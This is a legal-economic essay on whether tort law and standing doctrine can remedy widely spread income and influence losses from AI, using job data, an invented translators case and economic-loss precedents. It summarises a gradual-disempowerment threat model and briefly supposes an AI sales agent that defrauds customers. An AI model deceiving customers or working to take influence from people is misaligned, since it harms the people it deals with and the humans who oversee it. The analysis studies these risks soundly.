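# Whether the Law of Harm Can Recognise Widely Spread Losses from Advanced AI

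## Diffuse displacement and what a court must find before it gives a remedy

Civil law allows a person who has suffered harm to ask a court for an order against whoever caused it, usually an order to pay money. Tort law, the branch that covers most harms outside a contract, developed around disputes between a few people, such as whether a driver who ran a red light must pay for a cyclist's broken leg. As companies, governments and households give advanced AI systems the work and decisions that people used to handle, very many people may each lose some income or some say in how their society runs. Diffuse displacement is a loss of work, income or influence spread over many people, none of whom can show that a particular act caused their own share.

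Courts, particularly American ones, have dealt with widely spread losses before, using market-share liability, class actions and public nuisance. Market-share liability divides damages among the makers of a harmful product when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. A class action covers the claims of a large group in one lawsuit. Public nuisance is a claim about interference with something the community holds in common, such as passage on a highway. Whether any of these could apply to diffuse displacement depends on what the loss consists of and what a court must find before it can order a remedy.

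### Influence lost without a wrongdoer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the larger worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states generally give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing guarantees it. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so firms have to make things that wage earners want. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

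AI that does the work as well as people, and more cheaply, would weaken the tie. Money would no longer go mainly to workers, who would then have less to spend, and strikes would lose their force against employers who could use AI instead. A state that drew its revenue from AI profits would resemble the oil states, which live on rents and can ignore their citizens. Where a system already rewards conduct that is bad for people, AI might pursue the reward more effectively than people ever did. Kulveit and colleagues add that problems in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying, and a state that replaces lost wages with payments gains power over the people who depend on them. If this went far enough, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might be unable to secure even their own subsistence.

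Competition drives these steps, and that is the part of the argument that matters most for the law. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind one that does not. A human expert takes years to train, while a developer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Human labour also comes with minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions that have few equivalents for machines. Firms and students, expecting automation, stop investing in the skills it threatens, so human capacity shrinks before the machines are ready. No one has to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues write that it is enough for people and institutions to keep "following their local incentives", and most of the choices they describe are voluntary and, at present, lawful.

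Writers on risk management have run into much the same difficulty that a judge would face in looking for a wrongful act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on AI agents that work across organisations, acknowledges that each handover to AI "can look reasonable and remain well controlled" while the handovers together disempower people, but it places such effects outside its scope. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced six kinds of catastrophe from source to harm and found that gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no defining event. Its source, AI with general capabilities, is also largely wanted, which makes it hard to stop early.

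Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than before, through share ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but they have less say in economic decisions. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers lose interest in customers who hold an ever smaller share of the money.

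Judges know how to value losses such as hunger and eviction, even where they cannot say who owes the money. A claimant in a state of relative disempowerment, by contrast, might have more money than before and no loss to claim as damages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar condition, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but have lost all effective influence. It concedes that deciding which forms of influence matter requires a value judgement. All of this is forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults such gradual scenarios for major omissions.

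### What the job figures count

Employment is the part of the loss that economists can already try to measure. The United States now has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if white-collar employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 path. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, took this estimate from a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. AI may be the reason, but the researchers also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring spree.

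Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, less than half the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman estimated, as of June, AI was removing from the industries it affects. The comparison is rough because Goldman's estimate is a net figure from a model. A layoff is counted only if the company announces it and names AI as the reason, so the count leaves out hiring freezes, posts that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. A company may also blame AI for cuts it had other reasons to make. The reasons employers cite also change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

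Payroll records come closer to showing the mechanism. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring. The economists present these findings as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused. The pattern weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI existed.

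Other data are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either against earlier summers or against older graduates and young workers without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but do not count as unemployed did not change the result. The two studies are compatible, since a graduate who fails to become an analyst and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings jumped in October in fields vulnerable to AI, while hiring and layoff rates held steady. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that Goldman expected a "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. It seems that young people are finding it harder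 to enter exposed occupations, and that nobody yet has an estimate of AI's share of this that would withstand cross-examination.

A fall in hiring is hard for the law to address because a court can count the missing hires but cannot identify the people who would have been hired. Suppose a bank that used to hire fifty junior analysts a year now hires ten. Nobody is dismissed. If the bank never advertised the other forty posts, nobody applied for them. If it had, two thousand people might have applied, and nearly all of them would have been rejected anyway. Some of those who would have applied had already chosen another degree. Surveys also tend to miss these people. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI, but asking employed people about jobs they have lost cannot reveal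 jobs that people never got. Many of the missing analysts presumably have other jobs, perhaps among the 4.4 million. Even if one of them could prove that the bank would have hired her, she would still have to prove that she is worse off where she is.

### What a court asks for

According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), tort litigation works most smoothly when a court can trace responsibility to particular people or companies "harm by harm". Requirements vary by country and type of claim, but an ordinary civil case for damages has five parts, and a claimant who fails on any one generally loses.

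| What the court looks for | What the claimant has to show | Where diffuse displacement strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | A sufficient stake of their own in the dispute | When almost everyone has lost something, few people can show a stake that sets them apart. |
| Legal injury | A setback that the law treats as the violation of a right | Nobody has a general right to keep their customers, their rate of pay or their influence. |
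| Breach of duty | Conduct by the defendant that fell short of what the law required | Building, selling and buying a tool that works is ordinary business. |
| Causation | That they would have been better off without the wrongful conduct | Statistics can reveal a loss to a group and leave open which members bore it. |
| Remedy | Something within the court's power to order | Payment needs recipients whom the court can identify, and no order hands influence back to a population. |

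Causation depends on a counterfactual baseline, the world as it would have been without the wrongful conduct. In the cyclist's case, the baseline is an unbroken leg. For white-collar work, it is a trend line that economists draw from the years before the pandemic, and choosing different years would change the estimated loss. There may be no baseline at all for influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack outside reference points for judging how well a whole economy or state serves its people. The claimant must usually prove the facts as more likely than not, which is much harder for a career that never began than for a broken leg.

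Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a claimant must still show an injury that the law recognises and a link between that injury and the defendant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points to a growing body of scholarship that finds both strict and fault-based liability inadequate for harms from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, calls the fitness of existing liability law uncertain, because victims may be unable to trace a harm to a design choice and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. The victims it mentions are mainly people who used an AI system or dealt with one, whereas someone who loses clients to an AI system may never have done either.

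### The translators example

In an invented case, 100,000 translators together earn $5 billion a year, or $50,000 each on average. AI translation improves, and thousands of client firms switch to it, each for its own reasons. Some stop commissioning translations, while others use AI for the draft and pay a translator less to correct it. The profession's yearly earnings fall to $3.5 billion. Some translators earn less, some leave, and some people who would have replaced retiring translators never enter the profession. Experts attribute $1 billion of the fall to AI and the other $0.5 billion to different causes, such as a slump in publishing. Four developers supplied the AI, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market.

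The fall averages $15,000 per translator, of which AI accounts for $10,000, but few translators lost exactly that. A translator of poetry may have lost nothing, while a translator of washing-machine manuals may have lost nearly everything. AI's two-thirds share describes the total and doesn't establish why any particular client stopped calling. Translators also can't easily tell which developer's system replaced their work, because a client may have used an agency whose software ran on two developers' models in the same month.

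Something like this has happened to real translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found lower translator employment where people used it more. A statistical method designed to separate cause from coincidence supported the result. In an essay for Convoco, they estimated that about 28,000 translator jobs were never created between 2010 and 2023 as a result, so this loss also consists of posts that no one ever held. Their VoxEU column *Lost in translation* (2025) reported that better machine translation had also reduced demand for foreign-language skills well beyond the profession.

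*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and colleagues of freelancers on an online platform. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, while web developers completed more tasks and earned more.

The invented case is more favourable to claimants than a real one is likely to be. Its experts agree on the size of the loss and on AI's part in it, which nobody can yet establish for the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and the four developers' market shares are assumed to be known. If the translators still get no remedy on these facts, better data would not get them one. The $1.5 billion also covers only lost income, and excludes any loss of bargaining power or of influence over which books are translated and how they are worded.

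## Why lost income is often not a legal injury

In the translators example, AI costs the profession $1 billion a year, and everyone knows which four developers supplied it. A translator who sued would still have to show that somebody had violated one of her rights. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two meanings of "harm": a setback to a person's interests, such as health, savings or a career, and a wrong, which one person does to another by violating their right without justification or excuse. A driver who carelessly breaks a cyclist's leg does both. A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no mark wrongs the owner without setting back the owner's interests. If a shop wins a rival's customers with lower prices, the rival suffers a setback but isn't wronged. Feinberg argued that only setbacks that are also wrongs should count when legislators use harm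 as a reason to make conduct criminal. Civil courts draw a similar line, and lawyers call a loss that involves no violation of a right *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without injury.

Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, gave the most exact account of why such losses arise. In a 1913 article on the basic concepts of legal reasoning, he complained that judges used the word "right" for several things. A right in the strict sense always means that someone else has a duty. If a landowner has a right that a neighbour keep out, the neighbour has a duty to keep out. A privilege is only the absence of a duty. Someone with a privilege to sell bread does no wrong by selling it, but other people have no duty to buy it or to refrain from selling bread next door.

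The freedom to earn a living as a translator is mostly a privilege in this sense. In *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901), the English judge Lord Lindley argued that because a man was at liberty to deal with willing customers, everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld replied that the duty did not follow from the liberty. Judges might have good reasons to impose such a duty, for example to prohibit threats, but they would have to defend it on grounds of justice and policy. The translators would therefore need to persuade a court that developers owe them a duty not to take away their work, and judges have refused to recognise such duties for more than six hundred years.

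### Losing customers to a rival

In 1410 two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had been charging 40 pence or two shillings a quarter for each child, and because of the new school they could now get only 12 pence. They lost. One judge thought that teaching was a matter for the church courts. Another, Hankford, compared the masters to the owner of a mill whose neighbour builds a second mill and takes part of the profit. The owner loses money but has no claim unless the neighbour stops the water from reaching the first mill. He has a right to the water but not to the customers, and judges have kept to that distinction ever since.

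Even a company with a state charter could not recover income lost to a competitor. Massachusetts had authorised the Charles River Bridge Company to build a bridge between Boston and Charlestown and to charge tolls. In 1828 the legislature chartered a second bridge close by, which was to become free after a few years, and the first company lost its toll income. The company argued that the state had broken its contract, which the US Constitution forbids, rather than suing in tort. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Taney answered that the charter did not expressly promise a monopoly and that the Supreme Court would not read one into it. He was concerned about new technology, because if old charters carried implied monopolies, the turnpike companies could demand compensation from the railways that had taken their traffic. Justice Story, dissenting, thought that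 nobody would pay for the next bridge if the state could destroy its income once it succeeded. One could make the same argument about the years a translator spends learning Finnish, although the translator has no charter to rely on.

In *Mogul Steamship* (1892), a group of shipowners who carried tea from China had set out to drive a competitor, the Mogul company, from the trade. They offered a rebate to merchants who used only their ships, and cut their freight rates so far that Mogul could not carry tea at a profit. Mogul sued and lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The shipowners had wanted Mogul's business for themselves, and they had used no violence or fraud. In the court below, Lord Justice Bowen had accepted that deliberately damaging someone's trade is actionable unless there is just cause or excuse, but he held that competing for profit was a sufficient excuse.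 His colleague Lord Justice Fry said that courts had no power to draw a line between fair and unfair competition.

Bowen's formula left room for claims against a defendant with no such excuse, and the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed one in *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909). A village barber alleged that a rich banker had turned customers against him and then opened a rival barber shop solely to ruin him. The court held that these facts, if proved, would support a claim. Justice Elliott wrote that undercutting a rival is ordinarily legitimate, but that a man who opens a business at a loss, meaning to close it as soon as his victim has gone, is not really competing. The exception is narrow, because the barber would have had no claim if the banker had done the same things to own a profitable barber shop.

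American antitrust law has a version of the same rule. Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, took over bowling centres that could not pay for the equipment they had bought from it. Rival centres sued, arguing that the takeovers were illegal and that the failing centres would otherwise have closed and their customers would have gone elsewhere. A jury awarded the rivals more than $2 million, before the automatic tripling of damages, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Even if the takeovers were unlawful, the rivals had lost money because competition had continued, and the statute was meant to preserve competition. A claimant has to prove "antitrust injury", a loss that results from whatever makes the conduct unlawful. A competitor can therefore lose income because of an illegal act without suffering an injury that the statute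 recognises.

### Transfers through prices

Economists usually defend these results by counting the buyers' gains along with the sellers' losses. Suppose a client used to pay a translator $1,000 for a manual and now pays $100 for an AI translation of the same quality, which costs the developer $60 to supply. The client gains $900 and the developer $40. The translator loses the $1,000 fee but has that time free for other work. If she can earn $600 in that time, she is $400 worse off, and the gains exceed her loss by $540. If she instead keeps the job by cutting her price to $700, her $300 loss equals the client's gain.

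A "pecuniary externality" is an effect on outsiders that works only through prices. Pollution is different because dye dumped in a river causes a loss to the people downstream with no matching gain to their customers. If a court made every successful seller compensate its rivals, the seller would be paying for savings that had mostly gone to its customers, and many cheaper products would never reach the market.

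This defence adds up dollars, but a dollar can be worth more to some people than to others. If clients buy *x* pages and the price falls by *d* a page, clients gain *xd* and translators lose *xd*. If an extra dollar is worth *b* to a client and *s* to a translator, total welfare changes by *xd*(*b* − *s*), which is negative whenever the dollar is worth more to the translator. With complete insurance, translators would have bought cover against a fall in their earnings, which would remove the part of that gap that comes from risk. In 1986, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved more generally that when people cannot insure against every risk, or some know things that others do not, price changes have welfare effects that do not cancel out. A competitive economy will then generally be inefficient, and some combination of taxes and subsidies could in principle leave everyone better off.

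A translator who earns $50,000 a year and has a one-in-ten chance of losing half her income faces an expected loss of $2,500 a year. Buyers of translation have an equal expected gain. But if an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, she would pay up to about $3,350 a year to be rid of the risk. Nobody gains the other $850, which is the cost to her of bearing a risk she cannot pass on. Ordinary insurers don't sell cover against the decline of an occupation, because the people most eager to buy it would be those who already expected the decline, and the claims would all arrive together.

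Anton Korinek and Stiglitz applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper on income distribution and unemployment. With perfect insurance, or with redistribution that cost nothing, everyone could share in the gains from a machine that replaces workers. Without either, the machine can leave workers worse off and give them reason to resist it. Korinek and Stiglitz treat the fall in wages as a pecuniary externality that policy should address, for instance by taxing the resulting gains or shortening patents.

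Their argument refutes the claim that losses through prices never matter to society, but it is much less helpful to a translator in court. The uncompensated social cost in the calculation above is $850, whereas damages would aim to replace all of her lost income, including the part that her clients have gained. That cost also does not show that anyone acted wrongfully, since it arises because an insurance market is missing. These economists propose taxes, subsidies and changes to patent law, all of which need a legislature.

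### When the defendant was careless

The Gloucester schoolmaster and the Mogul company's rivals had broken no duty to anyone. Even when a defendant was plainly careless, courts refuse most claims for lost income if the loss is purely economic, meaning a financial loss that does not result from damage to the claimant's own body or property.

*Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927) is the usual starting point in the United States. The claimants had hired a steamship from its owners. While it was in dry dock, the dock company negligently damaged the propeller, and the claimants lost the use of the ship for two weeks. They won in two lower courts, but in the Supreme Court Holmes held that the damage to the propeller was "no wrong" to them. The dock company had wronged only the owners, who had already settled. The claimants had lost money only because of their contract with the owners, which the dock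 company knew nothing about.

Holmes gave the same reason as Hohfeld, that the dock had no duty to the hirers. Later judges have relied more on a practical worry, which James (1972) describes in *Limitations on Liability for Economic Loss Caused by Negligence*. The physical consequences of carelessness are usually limited, while the economic consequences can spread almost without end.

The collision in *State of Louisiana v. M/V Testbank* (Higginbotham, 1985) shows how economic losses spread. In July 1980 two ships collided in a channel connecting the Mississippi with the Gulf of Mexico, and about twelve tons of the toxic chemical pentachlorophenol went overboard. The Coast Guard closed the channel for almost three weeks, and fishing stopped across 400 square miles of water and marsh. Forty-one lawsuits followed, from shipping companies, marinas, seafood dealers, restaurants, bait shops and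 people who fished for pleasure. The trial judge dismissed all the claims for purely economic loss except those of commercial fishermen, oystermen, shrimpers and crabbers. The full appeals court reconsidered the rule that Holmes had applied and kept it. Judge Wisdom, who had urged the reconsideration, dissented.

New York's highest court reached the same result on land. In December 1997, part of a 39-storey office tower on Madison Avenue collapsed, and the authorities closed more than a dozen blocks for weeks. A delicatessen and other businesses that customers could not reach sued for lost income. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc.*, Kaye (2001) limited the owner's duty to people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. New York courts still apply this rule. New York Appellate Digest (2026) reported a June 2026 ruling against a developer that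 sought at least $16 million from the owner of the building next door. The developer blamed that building's condition for a stop-work order that had delayed its project. The appeals court held that the neighbour had no duty to the developer to prevent the delay and that the developer could not recover purely economic damages.

Cuéllar (2019) gives the fullest defence of the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court. In October 2015 a gas storage site outside Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. About 15,000 people moved out of the Porter Ranch neighbourhood and the surrounding area, and businesses there lost their customers. Enrolment at a martial arts school collapsed, and a building contractor lost a quarter of his trade. They sued on behalf of all businesses within five miles, and none of the named claimants alleged personal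 injury or property damage.

Cuéllar accepted that such losses were real and foreseeable, but rejected the claims because he could find no defensible limit on who should recover. A five-mile limit, for example, would compensate a shop 4.9 miles from the leak but not one 5.1 miles away, without a good reason for the difference. The shop's employees and suppliers would have lost income too. Time was as hard to limit as distance, because the claimants said trade would not fully return while the site remained in use. Tying compensation to the evacuation zone would give a company that had caused a disaster a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from officials. Cuéllar ended with Judge Cardozo's warning, from a 1931 case about a careless audit, against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

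Workers have fared no better than businesses. This matters because diffuse displacement is largely a loss of earnings. In 1875 an English court rejected a tunnelling contractor's claim partly because the same reasoning would make a person who flooded a mine liable for the wages of every miner left idle. Higginbotham cited American decisions against seamen whose ship was damaged in a collision and dockworkers whose dock was damaged. Cuéllar added four cases of employees who lost wages when a flood or an explosion closed their workplaces. All of these people could identify the event that stopped their pay and the day it stopped.

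### How well the reasons fit the rule

Fear of unlimited liability explains why judges want a limit, but the limit they chose also excludes claims that pose no such danger. In 2013, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case of a company that lost $28,828 when a New York City drawbridge failed to open and delayed its vessel. The company was the only claimant and its loss was small and exact, but it recovered nothing. Cuéllar conceded that under the rule a person with a slight physical injury can sue while a person whose business has failed cannot, and he called the rule only the "least-worst" available.

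Cuéllar also borrowed an argument about insurance from the *Testbank* court. A company cannot easily insure against every economic consequence of an accident, since no insurer could estimate the total, but a restaurant knows its own takings and could insure them fairly cheaply. He acknowledged that many existing policies might not have covered the losses at Porter Ranch. The argument fails altogether for workers in a declining occupation, who have no such insurance to buy, for reasons that Greenwald and Stiglitz's work brings out.

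William Bishop, an English legal scholar, offered a better economic reason in 1982. When an accident closes one street, customers eat and shop in another, so the second street gains much of what the first loses. Part of Porter Ranch's lost trade presumably went to wherever its residents had moved. On this view, the economic loss rule has the same basis as the competition cases, because many of the losses it excludes are transfers. Some are not, such as when a factory stands idle for a week and nobody else necessarily makes up the output.

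Courts make exceptions, such as for careless work that was meant to benefit the claimant. California courts have allowed claims by a woman who lost an inheritance because a notary bungled the will, and by a restaurant whose landlord's contractor finished the renovation late. New Jersey's supreme court went further in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a railway fire shut an airport terminal for twelve hours. It allowed an airline's claim because the railway had reason to know that its carelessness would affect a particular, identifiable group. Few other courts have followed that decision.

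Commercial fishermen are the best-known exception. They do not own the fish in the sea, so an oil spill damages none of their property, but in *Union Oil v. Oppen* (1974) a federal appeals court let them recover for the loss of their catch after a spill off California. The court relied partly on maritime law's traditional protection of seamen, and it refused to extend the decision to other businesses on the coast. *In re: Oil Spill* (Selby, 2012) describes this as the only commonly recognised exception in maritime law to a rule that critics consider unprincipled. Legislators later allowed more claims for oil spills. In California, for instance, people can claim lost profits without proving fault if they get at least 25 percent of their income from activities that use the damaged natural resources.

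Some legal systems have no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. Under article 1240 of the French Civil Code, a person whose fault causes damage must repair it, and the article does not distinguish financial damage from physical injury. French courts limit claims by requiring damage that is certain and direct. The claimant must also show fault, and taking a competitor's customers by fair means is not a fault in France, just as it was not a legal wrong in the Gloucester case. So even if American judges abandoned *Robins*, the translators would still have to overcome the competition cases.

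### Redress or deterrence

Whether these rules are defensible depends on what tort law is for. Ernest Weinrib, in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), argued that tort law corrects an injustice between two people. On his account, the claimant's right and the defendant's duty are two sides of one relationship, and a judge should not order payment because the defendant is rich or because the order would have good effects on others. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), described tort law as a way for victims to obtain redress from those who wronged them. Both accounts require a claimant to show a wrong to herself, and it isn't enough that the conduct wronged somebody else or was bad for society. If they are right, Holmes's remark about the propeller needs no further justification.

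In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, often by placing the cost on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. On that view, it is hard to see why a gas company should pay for headaches but not for restaurants' lost income. The trial judge in the gas leak litigation reasoned the same way, holding that companies will spend too little on preventing accidents if they escape part of the cost. Cuéllar replied that the company already had plenty of reason to prevent them, since some 50,000 people had brought claims that included property damage and it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures.

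Displacement by a useful product looks different from a gas leak under either theory. A defender of redress would say that nobody has violated the translators' rights, and a defender of deterrence would say that there is nothing to deter if clients gain more from AI translation than translators lose. The theories would lead to different results if the total effect were bad, as it would be if the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe came about. Calabresi's approach would then favour making developers pay for the losses, whether or not they had wronged anyone in particular. Under the theories of Weinrib and of Goldberg and Zipursky, developers would not be liable until lawmakers or judges recognised a new right.

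### A model that behaves like a wrongdoer

The most developed recent proposal to widen liability for AI, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would cover some purely economic losses. It gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. A human fraudster would be liable, but the AI system cannot be, because it isn't a legal person. The developer probably isn't liable either, because under existing negligence law it has only carelessly caused a stranger a pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader who carelessly lets a pet parrot escape. If a passer-by hears the parrot talk about share prices and invests as a result, the trader is not liable, and current doctrine does not distinguish between the two cases. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes".

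His solution is a duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. He argues that developers have promised governments they will guard against such behaviour, and that most people would think them morally bound to do so. People who deal with a deceptive model also depend on its developer's care, and courts have been more willing to protect purely financial interests where one side is dependent and vulnerable. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank that should have known an employee might commit fraud, although the victims' loss was purely economic. A developer, he says, is closer to the fraud than an employer is, because it made the agent rather than just hiring it.

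Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might also borrow from contract law, when a customer relies on an offer that a model made because it malfunctioned, or from the federal statute on computer intrusion. But he rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss as far too broad. He thinks even a general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a pupil turned to crime. The duties he proposes cover only models that malfunction or do what the law forbids people to do, so they leave out diffuse displacement. Like the second schoolmaster in Gloucester, a human translator who worked a thousand times faster than her colleagues and charged a tenth of their price would commit no tort or crime and break no contract. Ramakrishnan also suggests that courts infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, but a model that translates well has not malfunctioned.

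Writers on AI and tort law often make this omission. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that existing doctrines are flexible enough for AI and sorts its risks into three groups: systems that pursue goals other than those people gave them, systems that malfunction, and systems that people misuse. None of these groups includes a translation model that does what its maker intended for a customer with an honest purpose.

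### The two rules and the translators

The competition cases defeat most of the translators' claims in the example. The four developers want the translators' clients for themselves, just as the tea shippers wanted Mogul's, and each client has its own privilege to choose the cheaper service. To rely on *Tuttle v. Buck*, a translator would need evidence that a developer had entered the market solely to ruin her profession. That would be hard to show when the developer hopes to keep selling its product.

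A developer that sells translation below cost to gain users violates American antitrust law only if it is likely to recover its losses later by charging more (*Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, 1993). With four developers in the market, any one that raised its price later would risk losing clients to the other three. Writers who object to competition from AI-written books have mostly turned to copyright instead, which at least gives them a legal right to base a claim on.

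If the developer had been careless, the translators would have a different argument but would probably still lose. Suppose that the developer with 40 percent of the market negligently published inflated accuracy figures, and that clients dropped their translators as a result. A client who received a bad translation might have a claim under its contract. The translators, however, are in the same position as the ship's hirers in *Robins*, because their loss reached them only through their dealings with clients. Most of them also had no contract with those clients beyond the last job. Their best reply is the New Jersey case, because the 100,000 translators form a recognisable profession, the developer knew that they existed, and the experts agree on the total loss.

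Cuéllar's objections would still soon apply. Agencies, proofreaders and language teachers may lose income too, as the wider fall in demand for language skills suggests, and the loss has no clear end date. In a footnote, Cuéllar left open whether the difficulty of drawing lines persists "in cyberspace", citing a case about a data breach. But a company whose data has leaked can list the people in its files, while an AI developer has no list of the translators whom clients would otherwise have hired.

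The fishermen's exception is also hard to apply to translators. Like the fishermen, translators earn their living from something they do not own, in their case the demand for translation. But an oil spill destroys the fish, so nobody can catch them for a season. AI leaves the demand for translation as large as before, perhaps larger, and meets it by other means.

An individual translator might still win on unusual facts. If a developer's sales agent, human or artificial, falsely told clients that she had been convicted of fraud, defamation law might help her. Ramakrishnan's duty would matter if the agent was a machine. Holmes noted in *Robins* that someone who intentionally brings about a breach of contract may be liable. A developer that knowingly persuaded an agency to break a two-year contract with her could therefore owe her damages, but it would owe her nothing if it waited for the contract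 to expire. Many freelance translators are paid by the job and have no such contract.

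## Who may sue when nearly everyone is affected

An American federal court must decide whether a translator is entitled to sue a developer before it decides whether the developer violated her rights. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as requiring this entitlement, known as standing. In a 1983 article, Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, reduced the requirement to the question "What's it to you?" A translator who has lost her largest client can answer that easily, but it will be much harder for someone who objects that AI is changing who holds power in society and who has lost no more than anybody else.

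### Shared injuries and general grievances

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A claimant needs a concrete injury, particular to her, that has happened or is about to happen. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it, at least in part. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, wanted federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects abroad that might harm endangered species. Two of its members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and hoped to go back. Scalia, by then on the Supreme Court, held that a hope of returning some day was too vague to show an imminent injury. The statute allowed "any person" to sue over violations, but he held that Congress could not give everyone a right to sue merely because the government had broken the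 law. Lawyers call such a complaint a generalised grievance, and judges usually tell people to take it to their elected representatives.

A claimant does not lose standing just because many others have suffered the same injury. In 1973 the Court let a group of law students challenge a railway freight surcharge that they said would discourage recycling and leave more litter in the parks they used. Justice Stewart pointed out that if a widespread injury disqualified the people who suffered it, nobody could challenge the most harmful things a government does. The Court has since become much less willing to accept such a long causal chain, but it still accepts that a widely shared injury can support standing.

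In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have required it to publish its donors. Every voter in the country lacked the same information. Justice Breyer nevertheless found a concrete injury, because the voters said that a statute entitled them to the information and they could have used it to decide how to vote. He compared their position to a mass tort, in which thousands of people each have their own injury. He said courts turn away harms that are both widely shared and abstract, such as harm to the general interest in seeing the law obeyed. Justice Scalia dissented. He thought the claimants had nothing to set them apart from the public, since all voters lacked the information in the same way, and that it was the President's job to see that the Commission enforced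 the law.

In 1999 a group of private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts joined the court challenge to that refusal. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the nine justices in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), held that the state had standing because rising seas had begun to take coastal land it owned. The state could sue even though many others faced the same danger and a rule for American cars would only slow the warming. Chief Justice Roberts objected that climate change harms humanity at large and so, in his view, was not the particular injury that standing requires.

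On the majority's reasoning, the fact that there are 100,000 translators does not deny them standing, because lost fees are a concrete injury and each translator loses her own. Lost influence is closer to what the Court rejected in *Lujan*. A citizen whose vote or strike counts for a little less shares that loss with everyone. She also has no disclosure law to rely on, as the voters in *Akins* did, and no loss of land like Massachusetts's shrinking coastline.

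### When a statute is not enough

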